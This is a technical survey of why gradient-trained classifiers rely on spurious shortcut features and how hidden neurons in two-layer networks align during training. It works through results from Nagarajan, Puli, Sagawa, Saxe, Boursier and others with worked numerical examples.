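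Flipping some labels does not necessarily change this. For round classes with unit variance, Wang and Thrampoulidis show that the error of the maximum-margin readout, measured against noisy labels, can approach the flip rate, which is the lowest error achievable. One of their conditions is that d exceeds a constant times n|μ|², which limits the ratio n|μ|²/d. In the small case, the comparable signal-to-noise ratio is 100 divided by the squared length of a noise vector, which is 4 for the short noise vectors and 0.04 for the long ones.

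### When favouring high-variance directions helps

For round classes, the mean-difference direction is the Fisher direction, so training on a finite sample turns the classifier away from it only by fitting noise. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that the best ridge strength for two balanced Gaussian clouds is infinite, under both hinge and squared loss. As ridge strength goes to infinity, the classifier's direction approaches that of the first gradient step.

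Wang and Thrampoulidis reach a similar conclusion for covariances in which no eigenvalue dominates, where their error bound for squared loss keeps improving as the ridge gets stronger. In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) point out that a better bound doesn't necessarily mean a lower error. They show that, in this regime and without label flips, extra ridge changes the ratio of mean margin to spread by at most a constant factor. The gain may therefore be real, as it is in the simulations, but it is limited.

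A long tail of low-variance directions regularises the readout by itself, even when the readout fits every example, so little explicit regularisation is needed. With squared loss, clean labels and a strong enough mean, the ridge solution performs like (Σ + (Λ/n)·I)⁻¹μ, where Λ is the ridge strength plus the sum of the small eigenvalues in the tail. This has the same form as the early-stopping formula, with Λ/n in place of 4/t. The solution makes the Fisher correction where the variance is well above Λ/n and follows the mean difference elsewhere.

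More regularisation hurts when it removes a correction that the data could support. Tsigler and colleagues show that, for variances between λ₁ and λ_k, replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference reduces the ratio of mean margin to spread by a factor of at most (λ₁ + λ_k)/(2√(λ₁λ_k)). In the two-Gaussian example, where the variances are 9 and 0.25, this bound is 3.1 and the actual factor is 2.0. They also construct a problem in which the best ridge strength is negative.

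Wang and Thrampoulidis simulated such a case, with 30 examples and one pure-noise direction whose variance was ten times that of all the others combined. With 75 or 100 dimensions, some ridge regularization still reduced the error. With the larger numbers of dimensions they tried, up to 500, any ridge regularization increased the error because it weakened the correction that keeps the noisy direction out of w.

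By the detectability calculation, a direction is roughly worth learning if λv² exceeds about 1/n, where v is the Fisher vector's component along that direction. If these components are similar in size across directions, the high-variance directions are the ones that can be learned from n examples, and a readout that favours them leaves out mostly noise. If the low-variance directions have much larger components, as in the two-Gaussian example, favouring the high-variance ones discards information that could have been learned from a modest sample. If the high-variance direction is a shortcut, stopping early preserves the classifier's reliance on it.

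## When does the dominant feature win although another predicts the label perfectly?

A readout can rely on a shortcut for a long time, or permanently, even when another feature gives the right label on every example. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives a simple example with two coordinates. The reliable coordinate equals the label y, and the shortcut equals B·y with probability p and −B·y otherwise. The paper motivates this setup with photographs of cows and camels, where the animal's shape always determines the label and the background (grass or sand) usually agrees with it.

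Multiplying each input by its label gives (1, B) for the majority, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and (1, −B) for the minority. Any nonzero weight on the shortcut lowers the margin of one group, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0) for every B and every p below 1.

Gradient descent from zero first moves in the direction of the average label-signed input, (1, B(2p − 1)). With B = 3 and p = 0.9, this is (1, 2.4), 67 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction. The shortcut initially contributes B²(2p − 1) = 7.2 times as much to the score as the reliable coordinate does.

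### How long the shortcut lasts

Let a be the weight on the reliable coordinate, and let c be B times the weight on the shortcut, which is the size of the shortcut's contribution to the score. Majority examples have margin a + c and minority examples have margin a − c. Nagarajan and colleagues mostly use the exponential loss e^(−m), which is easier to solve than the logistic loss and behaves like it at large margins. Gradient flow then gives

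da/dt = e^(−a)·(p·e^(−c) + (1 − p)·e^c),

dc/dt = B²·e^(−a)·(p·e^(−c) − (1 − p)·e^c).

The contribution c stops growing when the two terms in the second bracket are equal, at

c = ½ log(p/(1 − p)),

or 1.10 for p = 0.9. At that value the first bracket equals 2√(p(1 − p)) = 0.6, so da/dt = 0.6e^(−a) and a grows like log(0.6t). The shortcut's contribution never comes back down. It only becomes small relative to a, at the 1/log t rate that governs the approach to the maximum-margin direction in general.

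| Time t | Reliable contribution | Shortcut contribution | Shortcut ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 |

Until about t = 3.3, the readout misclassifies every minority example. After that it classifies all four points correctly, so its accuracy on them would stay perfect even if the shortcut's agreement with the label reversed completely. Its remaining reliance on the shortcut can still cause errors on other inputs. At t = 1,000, it misclassifies a positive example if the example's shortcut coordinate is below about −17, and at t = 1,000,000 the threshold is about −36.

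The scale B affects how fast c settles but not its final value. Agreement with the label matters more. At t = 1,000, the ratio in the last column is 0.43 with p = 0.99 and 0.83 with p = 0.999.

Under the logistic loss, the misclassified minority pushes back less strongly, so c first overshoots to about 1.7 and then sinks back to 1.10. The minority stays misclassified until around t = 10. (With B = 1 the two label-signed inputs are perpendicular, and the problem is the earlier 90:10 case turned by 45 degrees.)

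Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of failure a statistical skew, because it comes from the proportions of the two groups. Their theorem about it covers reliable features with any number of coordinates, provided that these features have the same distribution in the majority as in the minority. For gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the reliable one is at most of order

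log(p/(1 − p)) / log t

and at least of order

log((1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))) / log t.

The full lower bound also depends on B and on the largest margin in the data. Both bounds are zero at p = ½. As p approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit, while the lower bound levels off at log 2 / log t. The four-point problem matches the upper bound to within a factor of about two.

In their own long training run on the four points, with logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent in batches of 32, the shortcut's share of the weight vector levelled off at a value that rose with p. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features, and proves that full-batch gradient descent then favours shortcuts while small-batch training favours strictly correct features. In the run on the four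 points, however, small batches did not remove the shortcut from the linear readout.

If p is exactly 1, there is no minority, so w never changes direction, as in the earlier (3, 1) case. An input with its shortcut reversed always gets the wrong label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves that for data with several shortcuts, the maximum-margin readout can have zero accuracy when every shortcut that no training example contradicts is reversed.

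### When the maximum-margin direction itself uses the shortcut

More training always helps on the four points. It isn't guaranteed to help when the reliable feature indicates the label more clearly in some examples than in others, because the maximum-margin direction may then also put weight on the shortcut.

Suppose the majority is large enough to include some hard examples, with reliable values as low as 0.5, while the few minority examples all have reliable values of at least 2. With B = 1, the closest label-signed inputs are (0.5, 1) and (2, −1). A readout that uses only the reliable coordinate needs a weight of 2 to give every example a margin of at least 1. The maximum-margin solution, (0.8, 0.6), achieves this with a length of only 1. It gives a new example with a reliable value of 0.5 and a reversed shortcut a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the readout misclassifies that example however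 long training lasts.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They measure it with two lengths. V_all is the length of the shortest weight vector that uses only reliable features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. V_min is the same length for the minority examples alone. Let s be the shortcut's contribution in the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that the smallest margin is 1. For B = 1, the informal version of their theorem is

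1 − 2√(V_min/V_all) ≤ s ≤ V_all/V_min − 1.

The lower bound comes from constructing a competing classifier with a small squared length. Its weight on the shortcut is 1/B, so the shortcut contributes 1 to each majority margin and −1 to each minority margin. Its reliable weights are twice a vector that, on its own, gives the minority a margin of 1 without making any majority margin negative. Every margin is therefore at least 1, and the squared length is 1/B² + 4V_min², if V_min includes the extra condition on the majority.

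A solution with a smaller shortcut contribution s has to get a margin of at least 1 − s from reliable features on every example, which takes a length of at least (1 − s)V_all. The maximum-margin solution cannot be longer than the competitor, so

s ≥ 1 − √(1/B² + 4V_min²)/V_all.

A further condition on the majority ensures that s is positive. This bound is tighter than the informal one when B is large. The upper bound follows from a similar argument. A positive s reduces the minority's margin by s, so the reliable features must give the minority a margin of 1 + s. This requires a length of at least (1 + s)V_min, and the whole solution cannot be longer than V_all.

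When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, V_min = V_all and the upper bound forces s to be zero, as in the four-point example. When the minority is much easier to fit, s is close to or above 1, and reversing the shortcut changes a margin of 1 to about −1 or less.

The theory assumes that fitting more examples requires a longer weight vector. Nagarajan and colleagues observe this on real images and suspect it happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they do not prove it.

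The theorems cover only what the paper calls easy-to-learn tasks. In these tasks, the reliable features determine the label, and their distribution does not change at test time. The shortcut is independent of the reliable features given the label, takes two values in training, and has its own coordinate. These restrictions rule out more obvious reasons for relying on a shortcut, such as reliable features that are noisy or hard to represent.

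Dropping a restriction can produce failures that look different. In one of their examples, the shortcut has many coordinates, each of which agrees with the label only slightly more than half the time. With enough coordinates, their sum agrees with the label on every training example, so the minority is effectively empty. They built a version from handwritten digits by adding a second image channel, whose pixels each agreed with the label with probability 0.55 in one part of the training data and 0.6 in another. When they reversed all these pixels at test time, accuracy fell to zero.

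### Tests on images and survey data

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the geometric skew on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They passed each image through 50,000 random ReLU units, which made the classes linearly separable, and added one shortcut coordinate with values ±100, about a tenth of the length of the other features. They then raised the shortcut's agreement with the label from 50% to 100% in training and set it to 0% in testing. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training agreement rose. The weight vector needed to fit the images without the shortcut also grew longer with the number of examples, as the explanation requires. Two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave similar results.

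A separate experiment isolates the statistical skew. Its control set contains two copies of every training image, one with a shortcut that agrees with the label and one with a shortcut that opposes it, so the set has neither kind of skew. In the comparison set, the agreeing copies are duplicated until they outnumber the opposing ones ten to one. Duplicating a point does not change the maximum-margin direction, so the two sets differ only in their proportions. Neural networks trained on the duplicated sets were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on both the digits and CIFAR-10.

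The duplicated digit set was 5.5 times as large, so the same number of passes through the data meant more training steps. According to the linear theory, the extra steps should have reduced the reliance, which makes the result more convincing. But on CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the control set was not fully robust, so these two skews don't fully explain a network's behavior.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin linear classifier on survey data to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using 20 features. Trained on the original data, it was perfectly accurate on held-out people and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then resampled the training set so that public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test examples where public transport agreed with the label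 and 57.2% accurate where it did not. Public transport's weight was only 0.12 of the length of w, up from 0.008, so a small weight on the shortcut can cause many errors when many examples lie near the boundary.

A shortcut can also be something a person would not notice. In one experiment, they tinted about 99.9% of 18,000 cat and dog photographs bluish and the rest greenish, without regard to the label. The accuracy of a network trained on these photographs fell by more than 20 percentage points when every test photograph was greenish. They attribute this to the difference between the two colour channels, which is a copy of the photograph in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. That difference therefore predicts the label in nearly all the training data but misleads on the test set, although colour and label are unrelated.

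### Noise that makes the minority cheap to fit

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add noise to the four-point problem. Each input has d coordinates. One is the shortcut, which is either B or −B, another is the reliable coordinate, which equals y, and the other d − 2 are independent standard Gaussian noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples.

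A linear readout trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10 reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but after 50,000 passes through the data its test accuracy was still below 40%. It classified about 90% of test examples correctly where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. The readout had 300 weights, fewer than the number of training examples, so it did not have the excess of parameters usually suspected when a model memorises.

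Their theorem concerns the maximum-margin direction for n examples, k of them in the minority. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n),
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the score than the reliable coordinate does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%, because their margins follow a Gaussian distribution with a negative mean.

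The proof again compares the squared lengths of two weight vectors. The first puts a weight of 1 on the reliable coordinate, which gives every example a margin of 1 at a squared length of 1. The second puts a weight of 1/B on the shortcut, which gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1, at a squared length of 1/B². It then fits the minority with noise by adding 2/d times the sum of the minority's label-signed noise vectors. Each noise vector has a squared length of about d and is nearly perpendicular to the others, so this raises each minority margin by about 2, from −1 to 1, and hardly affects the majority. It also adds about 4k/d to the squared length. When k is small compared with d and B is large, the second vector's total squared length is far below 1.

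Puli and colleagues also use a duality argument to rule out mixed solutions that use all three kinds of coordinate. They show that any separating readout that relies on the reliable coordinate at least as much as on the shortcut has a squared length of at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)). When d/k is large, this bound is close to 10k/d, which is larger than the alternative's 4k/d.

A corollary shows that the conclusion still holds when d is a fixed fraction of n, so that there are fewer weights than examples, provided the minority is a small enough share of the data. But the constants in the proof make this guarantee very weak. C₁ is roughly six million, so even one minority example among 1,000 would require about 50 million dimensions, and having fewer weights than examples would require more than 100 million examples. The experiment is far outside the range that the proof covers.

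A large-sample formula for Gaussian noise gives a better idea of when the effect really sets in. Let a and c be the reliable and shortcut contributions, and let r be the length of the noise part of w. With a 10% minority, a readout with these values can give every example a margin of at least 1 when

0.9·E[(1 − a − c + rg)₊²] + 0.1·E[(1 − a + c + rg)₊²] ≤ (d/n)·r²,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable, E is the average over it, and ₊ means that negative values count as zero. Minimising a² + (c/B)² + r² under this condition gives the maximum-margin readout. For n = 1,000 and B = 10 the results are approximately as follows.

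| Coordinates d | Reliable contribution | Shortcut contribution | Accuracy on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | nearly 100% |
| 750 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 900 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 38% |

The theorem's main conclusion therefore holds with realistic numbers. At d = 900, there are still fewer weights than examples, and the maximum-margin readout relies more on the shortcut than on a coordinate that always predicts the label correctly.

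But at d = 300, as in the experiment, the maximum-margin readout would be almost perfect, and its reliable contribution would be about ten times the length of its noise part. The readout that Puli and colleagues trained had accuracies of 90% and 30%, which imply a ratio of only about 0.4. These numbers suggest that the readout had learned the shortcut first, then fitted the minority with noise, and was still far from the maximum-margin direction despite a training loss of about 10⁻⁹. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the bias towards large margins.

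Puli and colleagues also object that the geometric-skew theorem shows only that the shortcut has a positive weight. They give an example where the weight is positive and test accuracy is still 100%. Their own theorem avoids this problem by comparing the two contributions directly.

### Larger models and an imperfect reliable feature

Earlier work had attributed the problem to the number of parameters. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) divided the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and measured the error on the group where it was highest. One image task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is the shortcut. The other was the water-bird task with its misleading backgrounds. In training, they weighted the groups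 so that each counted equally.

| Task and model | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|
| Hair colour, smallest network | 25.6% |
| Hair colour, large networks with no training errors | over 60% |
| Birds, logistic regression on 90 random features | 26.6% |
| Birds, the same with enough features to fit every example | at least 42.4% |

Average error fell in both tasks as the models got larger. The large models fitted the minority training examples perfectly but failed on new minority examples, so they had memorised the training examples.

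Equal weighting does not prevent this. It would remove the statistical skew from the four-point problem, since the first step would point along the reliable coordinate. But once a model can separate the training data, reweighting examples does not change the maximum-margin direction, whereas discarding majority examples does. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the hair-colour data, chosen so that the groups were equal in size, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

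Sagawa and colleagues prove a linear version in which the reliable coordinate is Gaussian with a mean set by the label, the shortcut coordinate is Gaussian with a mean set by the shortcut attribute, and N further coordinates contain noise of fixed total variance. The theorem requires a nearly noiseless shortcut, a reliable coordinate with variance of at least 1, at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples in every 2,001. For large enough N, the maximum-margin readout then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. In a similar setting with no noise coordinates, the reweighted readout has a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of infinite data.

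The proof compares two readouts by how many examples each must memorise. A readout that uses the shortcut memorises only the minority, so the squared length it needs grows with the number of minority examples. A readout that uses only the reliable coordinate must memorise the examples where that coordinate is misleading or too weak, which are a constant fraction of the whole dataset. When the minority is tiny, the readout that uses the shortcut needs a smaller squared length.

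In simulations with 3,000 examples, adding parameters raised the worst-group error only when the majority group was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the reliable features. With groups of equal size, larger models also had lower worst-group error.

The reliable feature in this analysis is noisy, so the shortcut adds information about the training labels, and even an ideal predictor would use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off in regression, where relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training set. The theorems of Puli and colleagues and of Nagarajan and colleagues show that a classifier can favor a shortcut even when it adds no such information. Together, the results suggest that the deciding factor is how long the weight vector must be to fit the minority with noise, compared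 with fitting everything with the reliable feature, rather than the number of parameters.

Large margins are not the only route to a permanent preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on squared loss, which penalises margins above 1. Their data form Gaussian clusters, and the shortcut dominates because most examples belong to clusters that share it. If the cluster means μ are perpendicular, the final weight along the mean of a cluster with share π of the data has size

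π|μ| / (σ² + π|μ|²),

where σ² is the average variance within clusters in each direction. For means of length 1 and a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance nearly vanishes when the clusters are tight. Lim and colleagues show that the preference can persist under training methods that limit margins, and conclude that the bias towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

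### The conditions side by side

The table applies to a readout trained from zero on the logistic or exponential loss, with a reliable feature that is always right.

| Condition | Effect during training | Effect on the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shortcut scale B | Raises the shortcut's first contribution in proportion to B² | None on the four points; makes the shortcut cheaper to use when noise can fit the minority |
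| Higher agreement with the label, p | Raises the first contribution and the level ½ log(p/(1 − p)) where it settles | None on the four points while p is below 1; at p = 1 the shortcut stays for good |
| Fewer distinct minority examples | Leaves fewer examples pushing against the shortcut | Makes the minority cheaper to fit separately, which favours the shortcut |
| More noise dimensions | Lets noise correct the minority in place of the reliable feature | Favours the shortcut; its contribution rises from 0.09 to 0.65 between d = 300 and d = 900 in the example above |
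| Longer training | Reduces relative reliance like 1/log t if the maximum-margin direction ignores the shortcut | None; if this direction uses the shortcut, more training cannot remove it |

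## Do the hidden neurons of a two-layer network line up in the same way?

A two-layer network puts a layer of hidden neurons between the input and the output:

f(x) = Σ a_k φ(w_k·x).

Neuron k has input weights w_k and an output weight a_k. The activation function φ is φ(v) = v in a linear network and max(0, v) in a ReLU network. The margin of an example is now y·f(x). For the logistic loss, gradient flow moves each neuron according to

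dw/dt = a·g and da/dt = w·g,

where g is the average of z over all examples, with each example multiplied by its residual weight and by the slope φ′(w·x).

If all the weights start small, f is close to zero on every example and every residual weight is close to 1/2. The slope of a ReLU is 1 on the examples that activate the neuron and 0 on the rest, so g points along the average label-signed input of the active examples. A neuron turns towards that average if its output weight is positive and away from it if its output weight is negative. The neurons affect each other only through f, so at this stage each one moves independently.

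Unlike a single-layer readout, a two-layer network cannot start at exactly zero, because both right-hand sides would be zero and nothing would move.

### Direction first, length later

The two equations keep a² − |w|² constant. If |a| = |w| at the start, the two stay equal and a never changes sign. With w = r·u, where r is the length and u the direction, a neuron with positive a follows

dr/dt = r(u·g) and du/dt = g − (u·g)u.

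(For negative a, both right-hand sides change sign.) The length r grows at a rate proportional to itself, so a neuron that starts very short stays short for a long time. The equation for the direction does not contain r, so a short neuron turns as fast as a long one.

In a linear network, g is z̄/2 for every neuron while the output is small. Let p be the component of w along z̄. Each of p and a changes at a rate of |z̄|/2 times the other, so their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks toward zero. The components of w perpendicular to z̄ keep their initial size. Every neuron therefore ends up along z̄ or −z̄, depending on the sign of p + a at the start. A neuron along −z̄ also has a negative output weight, so its contribution to the output has the same sign as that of a neuron along z̄.

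In the two-Gaussian example, |z̄| is 3.16. A neuron that starts perpendicular to z̄ with length 0.001 comes within 5 degrees of z̄ at t = 2.0, when its length is 0.011 and it adds 0.0004 to the average margin. That contribution reaches 0.1 at t = 3.7. If the neuron starts with length 0.000001 instead, it still aligns by t = 2.0, but its contribution doesn't reach 0.1 until t = 8.1.

### Two layers learn strong modes first

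A single linear layer learns several features at the same time, whereas a two-layer linear network can learn them almost one at a time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this for networks with several outputs in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between the target outputs and the inputs. Each mode pairs a direction in input space with a direction in output space, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are related.

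They assume squared loss, whitened inputs and starting weights that give each mode its own direction among the hidden units. The modes then evolve independently. Let b be the strength with which the network has learned a mode, which is the product of the mode's weights in the two layers. With time in units of one over the learning rate, and equal weights in both layers,

db/dt = 2b(s − b).

For a single layer trained on the same data, the equation is db/dt = s − b. The additional factor of b makes early growth exponential. From a starting value b₀, the two-layer network has learned half of the mode at

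t = log(s/b₀ − 1)/(2s).

If the weights in each layer start at size ε, then b₀ = ε² and this time is roughly (1/s)·log(1/ε).

The table shows the percentage of each mode that the network has learned when the two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and the weights in each layer start at 0.001.

| Time t | Either mode, single layer | Strong mode, two layers | Weak mode, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
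| 2 | 86% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 100% | 55% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 100% | 98% |

The single layer learns the strong mode three times as fast as the weak one in absolute terms, but the strong mode also has three times as far to go, so the ratio of their learned strengths stays at 3 to 1. In the two-layer network, the ratio at t = 3 is about 7,000 to 1. The loss, which is half the squared error, falls from 5 to 0.51 by then and is still 0.48 at t = 5, so someone watching it might conclude that training had finished.

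Saxe and colleagues derived their formula for special starting weights and compared it with simulations on 32 input patterns whose features came from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights also followed the predicted curves closely, though competition between modes delayed them somewhat. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

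*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the explanation for the first mode to inputs that are not whitened. Near zero, the weights of a mode with strength s grow like e^(st). When the weights of the strongest mode, with strength s₁, reach order 1, those of the next mode, with strength s₂, are only of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), or about 0.01 in the example. The network then approaches a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. It leaves the saddle as the strongest remaining mode grows, and the process repeats.

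Zhang and colleagues count a solution as simple if a network with few hidden units could express it. In a linear network, the number of units needed is the rank of the map from inputs to outputs. This rank increases by one at each step if the strengths are all different. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, by contrast, random differences in the starting weights let some units grow before others, so the order does not depend only on the data.

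A binary classifier with one output has only one mode, because its correlation matrix is the single row z̄. Its features all contribute to z̄ rather than separating into a sequence of modes, however different their strengths, and every neuron aligns with z̄.

After that, the combined readout Σ a_k w_k still turns. Let r and u now be its length and direction. If the weights in the two layers are balanced, then

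dr/dt = 2r(u·g) and du/dt = g − (u·g)u.

In a single layer, the length grows at a rate of u·g and the turning speed has an extra factor of 1/r. For the same g, a second layer therefore makes a short readout turn more slowly and a long one turn faster. Both kinds of network stop only where g = 0, so for the two Gaussian classes, the two-layer linear network also starts along the mean difference, at 18 degrees, and ends in the Fisher direction, at 85 degrees.

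### Which examples activate a ReLU neuron

ReLU neurons can align with other directions because g depends on which examples activate the neuron. Suppose every positive example is at (1, 0.5) and every negative example is at (−1, 0.5), with equal numbers of each. The mean-difference direction is (1, 0). A ReLU neuron that is active only on the positive class is pulled along (1, 0.5), which is 27 degrees from the mean-difference direction. Neurons with positive output weights therefore align with the positive class mean, and those with negative output weights align with the negative class mean. Neurons that become inactive on every example stop moving.

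If the data are symmetric, meaning that for every x there is also a −x with the opposite label, ReLU neurons behave like linear ones. A neuron with weights w is active on exactly one member of each pair, provided no example lies exactly on its boundary. Both members have the same label-signed input, so the pull is z̄/4 whatever the direction of w. The two-Gaussian population has this symmetry, so its ReLU neurons all align with the mean-difference direction, up to sign, at half the speed of linear neurons.

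Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, described the general case. They divide the space of weight vectors into sectors, each containing the vectors that activate the same examples. Within a sector the pull g is constant. Define

G(w) = w·g(w),

with g computed at zero output. Neurons with positive output weights turn so as to increase G on the unit sphere, and the others turn so as to decrease it. They settle at its local maxima and minima, which Maennel and colleagues call extremal vectors. These depend on the data but not on the number of neurons, so in the limit of very small starting weights even a huge network can learn only a finite set of functions.

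In one demonstration, a network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to fit five points with one-dimensional inputs. With small starting weights, it usually joined the points with straight segments. With larger ones, it produced a much less regular curve. During training, the kinks in the network's function moved and lined up while the loss was almost constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

To test the idealised account on handwritten digits, they also trained networks greedily, adding one neuron at a time. The greedy networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones when there were many training examples, but clearly less accurate when there were few. The limit of tiny starting weights therefore does not fully describe ordinary training.

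### Alignment when the class means coincide

XOR data show how much the activation function matters. Put two positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No linear readout separates them, and z̄ is zero, so a single layer starting from zero never moves. For a ReLU neuron under logistic loss,

G(w) = (|w₁| − |w₂|)/8.

This is largest on the first axis and smallest on the second. Neurons with positive output weights therefore align with (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and those with negative output weights align with (0, 1) or (0, −1). A balanced neuron that starts at 30 degrees with a positive output weight reaches the first axis after about 3.5 units of time, when its length has grown by only 37%.

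Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove for logistic loss that, as the starting weights tend to zero, each neuron either aligns with a direction where |G| is largest or stays too small to matter. The number of neurons needed to find any particular one of these directions with probability 1 − δ grows only like log(1/δ). The proof assumes a slightly smoothed ReLU and, for technical reasons, an odd number of input dimensions.

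Weaker extremal vectors drop out because neurons aligned with them grow more slowly. A neuron aligned with an extremal vector grows exponentially at a rate equal to the size of G there. If we move the negative XOR examples closer to the origin, to (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), neurons on the second axis grow half as fast. By the time neurons on the first axis have grown from 0.001 to 0.1, those on the second have reached only 0.01. So different directions develop in sequence, as modes do in a linear network, even though this network has a single output.

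Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that the dominant neurons keep roughly the same directions until their weights reach a small constant size. Up to that point, a wide network behaves like one with a single neuron for each dominant direction. For XOR-like data they follow training to zero loss and find that the reliance on a few features becomes stronger, assuming that a four-neuron network converges as it did in their experiments. (A linear feature in the same data would make z̄ non-zero and so compete with the XOR pattern for the neurons.)

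Maennel and colleagues' argument was partly heuristic. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) gives a proof for ReLU and leaky ReLU neurons, under squared and logistic loss. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. If the starting scale λ is below a threshold that depends on the data, neurons align in a time proportional to log(1/λ), while their weights are still small. The threshold does not depend on the number of neurons, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks.

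The theorem requires that G have no saddle points, near which a neuron could turn arbitrarily slowly. It also excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn towards. Unlike Tsoy and Konstantinov's result, it covers alignment with every local maximum and minimum of G, but it does not compare how fast the aligned neurons grow.

### From aligned neurons to a linear classifier

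On separable, symmetric data, early alignment leads to a classifier that is still linear at the end of training. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* proves this for leaky ReLU neurons and logistic loss, if the starting weights are small enough. All neurons first align with z̄ or −z̄. The network then behaves like one with two neurons, which converges in direction to the maximum-margin linear classifier. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(h−1)) for h neurons, which is at least 99.8% for ten. It can fail if all the neurons align in the same direction.

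Symmetry and separability alone would not ensure this outcome. A more general theorem guarantees only that a network like this one converges to a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Some of those directions give curved decision boundaries with smaller margins, even when the data are symmetric. The early alignment steers the network away from them.

Lyu and colleagues also show that the network can converge to a linear boundary when a curved one would have a larger margin. They start from any separable dataset with maximum-margin direction u* and add three positive examples. One lies far out along u*, so the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, points almost along u*. The other two lie far out on opposite sides, perpendicular to u* apart from a small positive component along it. These two positive examples become the support vectors. Because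 of the path training takes, the network then converges to a single leaky ReLU neuron along u*, whose linear boundary has a suboptimal margin.

### When alignment prevents a perfect fit

Boursier and Flammarion show that alignment can leave a network unable to fit its training data, however many neurons it has. Their example is regression on three points with squared loss. One dataset that meets their conditions has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and targets 1, 0.1 and 1, with a constant second coordinate of 1 as an offset. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, for example with φ(0.1 − x) + φ(x/0.9).

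When the network's output is zero, each example pulls on a neuron's weights in proportion to its target. Averaged over all three examples, the pull is (0, 0.7), and this is the only extremal vector. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active only at the left point is pulled in a direction that makes it active at the middle point, and then at the right one. So all neurons with positive output weights align with (0, 1), except those inactive at all three points, which never move. The aligned neurons act as one neuron whose output is the same for every input. That output grows until the network predicts 0.7 everywhere. This is the least-squares line, and the mean squared error stays at 0.18.

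A neuron with a positive output weight that is active only at the left point would now reduce the error, but none remains. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the prediction in the middle, but any ReLU active there is also active at one or both ends, where the prediction is already too low. To first order, lowering the prediction this way increases the error at the ends by at least as much as it reduces the error in the middle.

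In their simulation on a similar dataset, the neurons had aligned by about step 3,000 and were growing at step 6,500. After two million steps, the network was still on the least-squares line.

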